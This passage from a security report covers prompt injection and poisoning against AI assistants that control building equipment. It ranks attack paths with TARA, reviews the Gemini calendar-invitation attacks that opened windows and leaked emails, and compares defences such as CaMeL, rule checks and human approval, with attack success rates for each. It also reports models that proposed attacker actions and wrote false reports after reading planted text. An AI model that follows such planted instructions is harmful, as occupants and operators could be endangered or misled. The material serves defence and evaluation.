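
There appears to be no single standard that covers this whole test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance for models and agents, but only for automated benchmarks. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, excludes red-team and agent tests as well as the interpretation of results. AMTSO comes closest, but its examples are mostly software actions, such as sending data or changing a file. A reviewer therefore has to ask for the evidence itself:

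| Evidence | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The map, with tested and untested paths marked | Whether the team has treated an untested path as safe |
| Versions, settings and permissions of the copy | Whether it matches the system now in use |
| Counts for each stage and source, with the definition of success | Whether a high or low rate depends on a convenient denominator |
| The number of different cases, reruns and excluded runs, with 95% intervals | How much uncertainty remains |
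| Clean runs and genuine commands | Whether the assistant still does its job |
| The attackers' knowledge, time and number of attempts | How hard anyone tried to get past the defences |
| Human checks of the scoring, separated by model | Whether the judge's errors could explain the result |
| Complete records of individual trials | Whether the summary matches what happened |
| Changes since the test | Which results are out of date |

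The reviewer should choose several trials at random and follow each from the planted text to the controller's log. At least one should be an attack that worked with the defences off. If the team has no such example, its attacks may have been too weak to test the defences.

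## Ranking the threats and choosing controls

Testing shows which attack paths work, but not which to close first when the budget won't cover them all. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, gives carmakers a method for ranking attacks by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to carry out. The method also suits a building or a clinic, because these criteria apply to any equipment.

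### Threat analysis and risk assessment

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) summarises the steps of threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A team lists the assets and the ways an attacker could damage them, rates the harm, traces the attack paths and rates how feasible each path is. It then combines harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decides how to respond.

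The team rates the potential harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the method to energy storage, uses the highest of the four ratings as the overall rating. Averaging them would understate a threat that could cause severe injury but only negligible harm in the other three categories.

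The standard leaves the choice of feasibility scale to the team. In one of its examples, the team adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
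| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same harm, the team can use the rating of the easiest one. The standard's example matrix then gives the risk value:

| Harm | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
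|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The team can avoid a risk by dropping the function that causes it, reduce it with controls, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. The team then rates the remaining risk. If it retains a risk because it assumes, for example, that only employees can reach a sensor, it records that assumption so someone can check later whether it still holds.

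Feasibility ratings depend on assumptions about the attacker and about what is already public. Breier and Hou varied these assumptions for one hardware attack, and it received all four feasibility ratings. Once someone publishes a working method, the time needed may fall from six months to one, which takes 13 points off the total. The window of opportunity scores 0 for a car's owner and 10 for a thief who has to remove a part and put it back unnoticed. A team should therefore write down which attacker each rating assumes, using the positions on its map.

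Another of the standard's example scales rates feasibility only by how the attacker connects, and any attack that requires physical access is rated very low. Putting a mug of hot tea beside a sensor would get that rating, although any occupant could do it in seconds. On the five-factor scale, the same attack would score close to 0, which means high feasibility. The five-factor scale is therefore the better choice for buildings, where many people can touch the equipment.

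A poisoning attack can have many steps, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) warns that rating a whole attack tree at once is often unreliable, so it scores each attack method separately. If a team cannot estimate feasibility, it can follow *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* and base its decision on harm alone. This is cautious, but it gives an attack that takes five minutes the same rank as one that takes a year if both would cause the same harm.

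None of these factors covers the chance that a model will follow a planted instruction. The team can note the measured success rate of such attacks beside the rating, but a low rate shouldn't lower the rating much if the attacker can keep trying without penalty.

### How the Gemini study rated an open window

Nassi and colleagues adapted TARA for users of Google's Gemini assistants, which they had attacked through calendar invitations. They used five levels of harm, from negligible to critical, and rated likelihood as the average of six scores between 0 and 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The additional factor is how much the victim has to do. For most of the attacks, the text describes someone with a laptop (3), ordinary computing skills (2), unlimited opportunity (3), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day's preparation (3), and a victim who asks an everyday question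 (2):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Thirteen of the 14 threats received that rating, so the ranking depended almost entirely on harm.

| Risk before fixes | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows, streaming video of the user, leaking emails, spreading a worm |
| Very high | Leaking meetings, phishing |
| High | Abusive replies, switching on the boiler, controlling lights, locating the user |
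| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The study reports that 73% of the threats were high or critical, but its list has 10 of 14, or 71%. The 73% matches 11 of 15, probably because the study's summary table lists video streaming twice, once for invitations and once for emails.

It rates the operational harm from control of home appliances as minor because the user can easily reverse it. The overall rating uses the worst category. For the boiler and the lights, that category is safety, where the effect is moderate, so the risk is high. An open window is rated severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home.

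An action is easy to reverse only if someone notices it. Nassi and colleagues make this point about money, since a user who is away may not discover for days that the boiler is on. The same applies to safety. Turning off the heating in January is a nuisance to a healthy adult at home but could seriously harm a frail person living alone. Turning off the cooling overnight hardly matters in a meeting room but could ruin vaccines in a clinic's storeroom. A tool such as "set temperature" may therefore need a separate rating for each room, depending on who and what is in it and how soon anyone would notice a change.

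Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk after a proposed set of fixes, including input checks, confirmation by the user and limits on agents starting other agents. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, PhD-level skill in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

This average is just below 1.2, the cut-off for "unlikely". Six threats fell to medium, four to low and four to very low. These ratings are estimates because the researchers did not retest the attacks. The proposed fixes also differ from the ones Google deployed. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the open-window threat to high. Yair's later notification attack got past Google's deployed fixes, which is a reason to doubt that attackers would need months and a computing cluster.

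The estimated improvement came entirely from making attacks harder, while the harm ratings stayed the same. Controls that limit what a command can do reduce the harm, and their value doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's skill.

### Controls on what the model reads

The earliest chance to stop planted text is before a document enters the knowledge base. A list of approved documents keeps out files that nobody has reviewed. Manufacturers can also add a digital signature to a file using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the key's owner and has not changed since it was signed. This would stop an intruder who replaced a manual on a download page but did not have the key. However, the building's operator has to persuade suppliers to sign their files, and many old manuals will never have a signature.

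A signature proves where a document came from, but not that its contents are true. If a dishonest employee puts a false temperature into a manual before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid. It will also be valid on a genuine manual for the wrong model, or on an old edition that the manufacturer has since corrected.

Keeping separate stores for different writers limits what each writer can influence. To answer a question about a normal temperature, the assistant could search only manufacturers' manuals and the building's own test records, which would exclude contractors' notes. The drawback is that the assistant may miss a contractor's correct explanation of an odd alarm. The separation fails when text moves between stores, for example when the assistant summarises a note and saves the summary as a maintenance record. It also fails when software loses track of a source.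 *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that one system, FIDES, treats any text without a label as trusted. Putting labels inside the text does not solve this, because an attacker can write them too. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes an attack that fakes such labels and defeats most of the defences tested against it.

Typed telemetry fields keep a device's text from reaching the model, but engineers lose the free-text messages that some devices use to explain faults. False numbers can still reach the model.

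A filter such as DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, can remove planted instructions from retrieved text but not false facts. In tests, it reduced the usefulness of the models' answers by only about 1% on average, though it might delete a genuine repair step from a manual. The tests did not include attacks optimised by software.

### Controls on what the model can do

Read-only access blocks any attack that depends on the assistant changing equipment. Someone else then has to make every change, so the building loses the benefit of automatic adjustment. The assistant can still cause harm by giving an engineer false advice, or through any other channel it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send email, where an attacker could leak data in a plausible message.

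If the assistant must take actions, ordinary software outside the model can check each one against fixed rules. A planted instruction cannot change these rules, even if the model follows it. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested this approach on 13 tasks with simulated tools, one of which changed a setpoint. They ran 156 attacks against each defence on each of two small open models.

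| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attacks that succeeded, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, and marks around outside text | 42% | 40% |
| Marks and a language-model detector | 10% | 0% |
| Rules: a list of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Rules: careful checks on the values sent to tools | 9% | 22% |
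| Rules: only what the user's task requires | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Under the strictest rules, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks succeeded. All 14 successful attacks put a false statement into a report that the model was allowed to write. Rules can stop an assistant from opening a valve, but they cannot verify what it reports about the valve.

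The near-zero rates partly result from the test's design, because Aljumaily and colleagues used the same list of authorised actions to set the strictest rules and to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The detector did better than the rules on the larger model, but it was tested on a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to fool it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites a study in which attackers who knew the defences broke twelve defences that acted on the model or its input, most with success rates above 90%.

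Rules also fail when their programmer overlooks something. Simple value checks would have let through 18 of 33 harmful variations on the attacks, careful checks 6, and the strictest rules 1. One variation sent a setpoint as text instead of as a number.

The effect on task completion varies a lot. With the strictest rules, the larger model completed as many ordinary tasks as before, and the smaller one completed more (71%, up from 50%) because the rules blocked its own mistakes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, whose authors work for a company that builds such tools, reports a less favourable result for Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and made about 15 times as many calls to a model.

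CaMeL, another design, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. A planning model receives the engineer's question but no documents, and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns values to the program. For the air-handler alarm, the program might look up the alarm code, have the second model find the normal temperature in the manual, and show that temperature to the engineer. An instruction hidden in the manual could not add a step that changed a setpoint.

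Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, running 949 attack trials on each of five models. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed outside text to another as part of an instruction. The Doorman system for commercial buildings may have the same weakness. No attack succeeded once the researchers made the software track outside text as it moved between agents. Most of the measured benefit came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though these attacks also came from a fixed benchmark.

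On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Tracking text between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Developers also had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any data.

CaMeL does not protect against false data. The reading model would still return 16 °C from the altered manual. If the program lowers the setpoint whenever a room is above 24 °C, a false sensor reading can still trigger this.

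Some tasks also require outside text to influence an action, such as when an assistant reads work orders at night and adjusts rooms accordingly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls this the deepest open problem in the field. The usual response is to ask a person.

The person approving a command needs to see the exact command and the sources behind it. Checking these takes time, and people who approve many requests stop reading them carefully. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially caught 90% of bad requests but became less reliable as requests piled up. With no other rules, an attacker-controlled model eventually got a severe action approved in every trial. Automatically refusing every request after the first reduced this to 17% of trials, while refusing every request after the second reduced it to 37%. These figures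 depend on assumptions about the reviewer, since no real people took part. Even a careful reviewer can approve a false value, as the engineer does with the altered manual.

The last barrier is equipment that works without the assistant, such as a thermostat that prevents pipes from freezing or an interlock on a pump. It can block a dangerous command regardless of why the assistant sent it. It costs money to install and test, and it fails if it relies on the same falsified sensor as the assistant or if someone has bypassed it. It also covers only the dangers its designers foresaw; frost protection, for example, will not stop someone from making a meeting room uncomfortable.

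### Logs and clean-up

A log can shorten an attack if someone reads it, but it does not block one. It should record the full context, the source of each passage, and every action the assistant proposed or took. Storage is cheap, but the log may reveal who was in the building and when. It also becomes another attack surface if a different assistant later summarises it.

Removing a bad passage also means finding its copies in search indexes, saved preferences and the assistant's own work orders. If the system records which passages were in the context each time the assistant saved something, ordinary software can find everything the bad passage might have affected. Without that record, the owner may have to restore an old backup and lose months of genuine notes. In either case, someone should then repeat the question that produced the false answer to check that it no longer appears.

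### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary, and its definition of operational technology includes building management systems. It states that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

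Its reason is reliability, since a model may invent a plausible but false answer. It lists prompt injection as a separate risk, so the position would still apply to a model that no attacker could fool. "Safety" here means preventing equipment from harming people or property. Choosing whether to close a smoke damper would count as a safety decision, but choosing between 21 °C and 22 °C for a meeting room normally would not.

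CISA and its partners also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. Data should flow from the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. If the AI fails, the equipment should return to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, which would make it easier to tell whether an assistant or an engineer changed a setpoint. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses; in a building, staff could go to floor 3 and listen to the fan.

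### Ranking the two paths in the office

The fictional office building has two mapped attack paths to rank. In one, a contractor writes a note requesting 19 °C in the meeting rooms. In the other, an altered manual lists the air handler's supply temperature as 16 °C instead of 13 °C. The ratings assume that the attackers are a contractor with an account and a supplier employee who can edit the supplier's download page.

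| Factor | Contractor's note | Altered manual |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 7, high | 16, medium |
| Harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Risk value | 3 | 2 |

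The contractor's note ranks first. This ranking depends on the judgment that staff download a given manual only once in several years. If the supplier sent out new editions automatically, the window of opportunity would be rated easy, and the two paths would tie with totals of 7. If the air handler also cooled a server room, the altered manual could cause severe harm, which would raise its risk value to 4 and move it to the top. The supplier might also rank the altered manual first, because the same page could reach all its customers.

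To deal with the note, the owner splits the nightly run in two. One program adjusts the rooms using only typed readings and receives no free text, so it may not need a language model. The assistant still reads the work orders, but it has no tools at night and leaves its proposals for the engineer. The controller also keeps every automatic or assistant-proposed room setting within 1 °C of the building's fixed schedule. It measures from the schedule rather than the current setting so that nightly changes of 1 °C can't accumulate.

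A contractor with a genuine request now has to wait until morning, and the building may lose some energy savings. But a planted note can now change a room's temperature by at most 1 °C, and only if the engineer approves it. The harm becomes negligible and the risk value falls to 1.

For the manual, the owner uses the commissioning record, which lists the settings that engineers measured when they installed the unit. Whenever the assistant proposes a supply temperature, ordinary software displays the recorded 13 °C beside it. A proposal outside the recorded range needs a second engineer's approval. To succeed reliably, the attacker would also have to change the record, which might take a month (4) and confidential knowledge of the site (7):

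4 + 3 + 7 + 10 + 0 = 24

The control lowers feasibility from medium to low, but the risk value stays at 2 because the matrix assigns 2 to both levels when the harm is moderate. A team that looked only at the risk value would conclude that the control had no effect.

The owner retains several risks. Someone can still use a mug of tea to shift a room's setting by up to 1 °C. A false sentence in a morning report can waste an engineer's time or hide a fault. Units without a commissioning record have no second source until someone measures them. A dishonest administrator could change the limits. The owner also records the assumption that the air handler on floor 3 serves only ordinary offices. If a tenant there installs a server room, the owner has to rate both paths again.
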